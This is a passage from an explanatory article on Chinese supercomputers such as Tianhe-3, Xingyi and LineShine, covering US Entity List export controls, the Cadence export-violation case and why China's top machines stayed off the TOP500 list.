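The main gap in the evidence is the size of the second phase, which the centre has not published. To bring Xingyi to one exaflop, the upgrade would have needed to add 970 petaflops, more than 30 times the capacity of the first phase. The October 2025 notice describes better support for AI and for combining it with scientific simulation, but does not mention an expansion on that scale. Even an upgrade that large would have made Xingyi a separate exascale machine in Guangzhou, four years after the first reports of Tianhe-3's LINPACK run.

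## US export controls and China's absence from the TOP500

The US government has restricted exports to NUDT, and to the centres that run Tianhe-3 and Xingyi, since February 2015. Some commentators think Chinese operators keep their fastest machines off the TOP500 for fear of further restrictions. This explanation became harder to believe in June 2026, when LineShine, whose centre in Shenzhen was already under similar controls, took first place on the list.

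### The Entity List

The Entity List names foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled American goods, software or technology without a licence. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, adds organisations by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote. To add one, the committee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that it has acted, or may act, against US national security or foreign policy interests.

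How much an Entity List entry restricts exports depends on its licence policy. An exporter has some chance of getting a licence under case-by-case review, but very little under a presumption of denial.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) added NUDT and the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to the list from 18 February 2015. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, said that NUDT had used American processors and boards to build Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, and that the US government believed these machines were used for "nuclear explosive activities". Licence applications for exports to the four Chinese organisations would be reviewed case by case, while those for the seven Pakistani and Emirati parties in the same rule faced a presumption of denial. Even so, NUDT had to replace the Intel accelerators it had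 planned for Tianhe-2A.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) reported that NUDT had kept buying under the name "Hunan Guofang Keji University", using four addresses that were not on the list. The bureau added the alias and the addresses to NUDT's entry, which now carried a presumption of denial. The same rule listed the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, Sugon and three companies linked to Sugon, including the designer of the Hygon chips. The bureau described NUDT, Sugon and the Wuxi institute as the leaders of China's exascale development.

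The third round took effect on 8 April 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) covered the chip designer Phytium, two organisations that develop Sunway processors, and the supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou. Licence applications for exports to any of the seven faced a presumption of denial. The bureau accused them of supporting China's "military actors", its military modernisation "and/or" its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but didn't specify which organisation had done what.

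### Evidence of military use

These three listing rules give the US government's conclusions but very little of its evidence, and none of them mentions Tianhe-3 by name. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called supercomputers vital for many modern weapons, "perhaps almost all" of them, which is an argument about what such machines can do.

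In a Washington Post investigation, *China Builds Advanced Weapons Systems Using American Chip Technology*, Nakashima and Shih (2021) traced Phytium's chips to the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center in Sichuan. A major general runs the centre, which has been on the Entity List since 1999 for contributing to missile proliferation. According to former US officials and Western analysts, many of them anonymous, a supercomputer there simulates the heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The University of Colorado Boulder (2021) republished most of the Post article.

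Designing such a missile means analysing hundreds or thousands of combinations of heat, lift and drag. Iain Boyd, who directs a national security centre at the university, told the reporters that this could take a decade without supercomputers.

The evidence that the aerodynamics centre used Phytium processors is stronger than the evidence for the weapons work. The centre's own scientists wrote in 2018 and 2019 that their machine used the processors, but their papers do not discuss hypersonic weapons. The reporters relied on interviews for the weapons claim.

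The aerodynamics centre was also among the organisations that tried the 2018 Tianhe-3 prototype, and Nakashima and Shih name it as a partner in developing the full machine, along with NUDT, Phytium and the Tianjin centre. Military research on Tianhe-3 is therefore likely, although the calculations known to have run on MT-3000 machines, such as those on reactor steel, have civilian uses. Nakashima and Shih also write, citing Chinese state media, that Tianhe-3 uses Phytium 2000-series chips, but that is true of only a small part of the prototype.

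### How American technology still reached NUDT

The 2015 listing was narrow enough to leave out Phytium, a company closely tied to the Tianjin centre. The centre, a state-owned electronics group and the city government had founded Phytium in August 2014, six months before the centre was listed. Phytium was not listed until 2021. Before then, it could legally use American design software and have its chips made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, whose factories depend on American equipment.

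Another Taiwanese company, Alchip, handled the last stage of design. Its finance chief told the Washington Post that Phytium had signed an agreement not to use the chips for military purposes. TSMC said it was not aware of any of its products being destined for such use.

NUDT also illegally obtained American design tools from Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company that makes software and hardware for designing chips and testing them before manufacture. Cadence agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to conspiring to break export controls, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*.

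Cadence's export control officer had warned staff about NUDT's listing on the day it took effect, but employees of the Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university through an alias, the Central South CAD Center. In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to use the alias in English and NUDT's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". The subsidiary's staff installed hardware on NUDT's campus in Changsha, and NUDT personnel downloaded software from Cadence's website.

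Cadence made at least 59 such exports before it ended the relationship in September 2020. A month later it let the Central South CAD Center transfer its contracts to Phytium, and it sent Phytium software and technology until February 2021. The company agreed to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties.

The exports span most of the period when NUDT was developing its own accelerators. Chips that Chinese officials present as domestic may therefore have been designed partly with American tools, though the Justice Department does not identify any such chip. The case also shows that using an unlisted name can be enough to get round the Entity List. The 2019 revision added one alias for NUDT, but not the one Cadence's staff were using.

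### The 2022 rules

When Phytium went on the list, analysts told the Washington Post that China would find ways around the controls unless the United States also restricted foreign factories that use American tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) did this in October 2022 by extending the licence requirement to many goods made outside the United States with American technology, software or equipment.

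A new footnote 4 marks the entries of 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. A foreign manufacturer needs a licence for a product within the rule's scope if the manufacturer knows that one of these organisations is a party to the deal or involved in the product's use. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts the four organisations listed in 2015 and the seven listed in April 2021 among the 28, so the footnote covers NUDT, Phytium and the centres in Tianjin, Guangzhou and Shenzhen.

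The other new control applies to supercomputers in China, regardless of who owns them. The bureau defines a supercomputer as a system with a peak of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). Exporters need a licence for covered items that will help to design, build, run or repair one. This includes spare parts that could normally go to China without a licence. The bureau applies a presumption of denial, and it expected only five additional applications a year.

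Tianhe-3 far exceeds the speed threshold, and Tianhe-2A just passes it with 100.7 petaflops. Xingyi's first phase, at 30 petaflops, falls well short, but this makes little practical difference because suppliers to the Guangzhou centre need licences anyway. NUDT was still on the Entity List on 29 April 2026, with a footnote 4 designation and a presumption of denial for licence applications, according to *National University of Defense Technology (NUDT)* (2026), a compilation of official screening data.

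### LineShine and what a TOP500 entry discloses

Sunway TaihuLight last led the TOP500 in November 2017, and sixteen lists passed before another Chinese machine, LineShine, took first place. The upgraded Tianhe-2A entered the list in 2018, and after that China's flagships stopped appearing.

LineShine ended China's absence from the TOP500 in June 2026 with a sustained performance of 2.198 exaflops. It was the first machine to exceed two exaflops on LINPACK, according to Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026). El Capitan, the fastest American machine, sustains 1.809 exaflops (Dongarra, *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, 2026). LineShine still ranked first in November (Shilov, *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, 2026).

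Yutong Lu, who had launched Xingyi without giving performance figures, was LineShine's chief designer and now directs the Shenzhen centre. LineShine's TOP500 entry, under the name LingKun, gives the core count, the processor's name and clock speed, the network, the software, the power consumption and several benchmark results. Readers can calculate many other details from these figures with simple arithmetic.

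| Published figure | What follows from it |
|---|---|
| 13,789,440 cores, 304 per processor | 45,360 processors |
| Peak of 2,735.82 petaflops at 1.55 gigahertz | 60.3 teraflops per processor; 128 operations per core per cycle |
| Sustained performance of 2,198.40 petaflops | 80.4% efficiency |
| Power of 42.22 megawatts | 52 gigaflops per watt on LINPACK |
| Largest problem of 37,647,359 equations | At least 11.3 petabytes of memory; a run of about 4.5 hours |

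The last row follows from how LINPACK works. Solving n equations takes about 2n³/3 operations, or 3.56 × 10^22 for n = 37,647,359. At 2.198 × 10^18 operations a second, the run lasts about 16,180 seconds, or 4.5 hours. The machine must also hold a table of n × n numbers at eight bytes each, which takes 11.3 petabytes. That nearly fills LineShine's main memory, which Dongarra puts at about 11.5 petabytes.

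The same problem would fit on Tianhe-3, whose 110,000 nodes have 128 gigabytes of memory each, or about 14 petabytes in total. At a sustained speed of 0.95 exaflops, the run would take a little over ten hours. It would take few resources compared with building the machine, so the operators have probably chosen not to disclose a result. A TOP500 entry would show whether Tianhe-3 has about 110,000 nodes or closer to 139,000.

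However, a TOP500 entry need not include who made the chips. Dongarra notes that the manufacturer and fabrication process of LineShine's LX2 processor "are not stated". Morgan (2026) reports in *A Deep Dive On China's "LineShine" All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer* that the Shenzhen centre designed the chip with Huawei.

### Why the Tianhe results are missing

Chinese officials have discussed the sanctions, but the explanations for the missing results come from commentators. The day after the April 2021 listing, the foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian accused Washington of defending a "technological monopoly". He said Chinese supercomputers were still "leaping to the leading position in the world", but did not explain why the newest ones were absent from the ranking. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times inferred that the Guangzhou centre withheld Xingyi's specifications to avoid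 provoking more sanctions.

That inference looks weak, because the centre's own branch disclosed the peak performance six months later and a 30-petaflop machine would have attracted little attention on the TOP500.

The argument is stronger for Tianhe-3, but the dates complicate it. The reported LINPACK runs on Tianhe-3 and Sunway OceanLight, the other Chinese exascale machine, took place in March 2021, a month before Phytium and the Sunway chip designers were added to the Entity List. The listing came too late to prevent the runs but early enough to influence a decision about the June 2021 ranking. By then NUDT and the Tianjin centre had been on the list for six years and had little left to lose. Their suppliers had more to lose, especially Phytium, which was still buying from TSMC.

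If China kept its exascale machines off the TOP500 to avoid new US export controls, it did not succeed. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited China's rapid progress towards exascale computing as a reason for its October 2022 rules, although no Chinese exascale machine had appeared on the list. The rules also left the operators with much less to protect by staying quiet, yet Tianhe-3 remained unlisted.

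A wish to hide who made the chips could explain some of this. NUDT has published the MT-3000's design in detail without naming the manufacturer, and a TOP500 entry could omit the name too, as LineShine's did. But an entry would still confirm how many MT-3000s NUDT had obtained and roughly when, which would help outsiders work out which factories could have produced them. This would have mattered most if a foreign factory made the chips, but there is no public evidence that one did.

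Chinese operators may also have withheld results to avoid ranking below first. This doesn't explain 2021 well, because Tianhe-3 would almost certainly have beaten that year's leader, Japan's Fugaku, which sustained less than half an exaflop. It is a better explanation for later years, because the American machine Frontier, which entered service in May 2022, sustained 1.19 exaflops, about the same as the higher estimate for Tianhe-3 and well above the lower one. But before 2019, Chinese operators published results that did not come first, including Tianhe-2A's. Morgan thinks China preferred to let word of its exascale machines reach American experts without boasting about them, but he cites no Chinese source for this.

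LineShine is the best test of the sanctions explanation so far. The Shenzhen centre had been on the Entity List for five years when it submitted LineShine's result, and the TOP500 entry gives the manufacturer as "Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center", one of the aliases in the 2021 listing. Fear of sanctions did not stop this operator from publishing. The explanation could still hold for Tianhe-3 if Tianhe-3's chips came from a supplier that Washington could cut off and LineShine's did not.

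Neither Tianhe machine followed LineShine onto the list in 2026. At its estimated speed, Tianhe-3 would now rank behind LineShine, El Capitan and Frontier. Submitting a result would bring NUDT much less prestige than it would have in 2021, and it would still disclose the machine's size.
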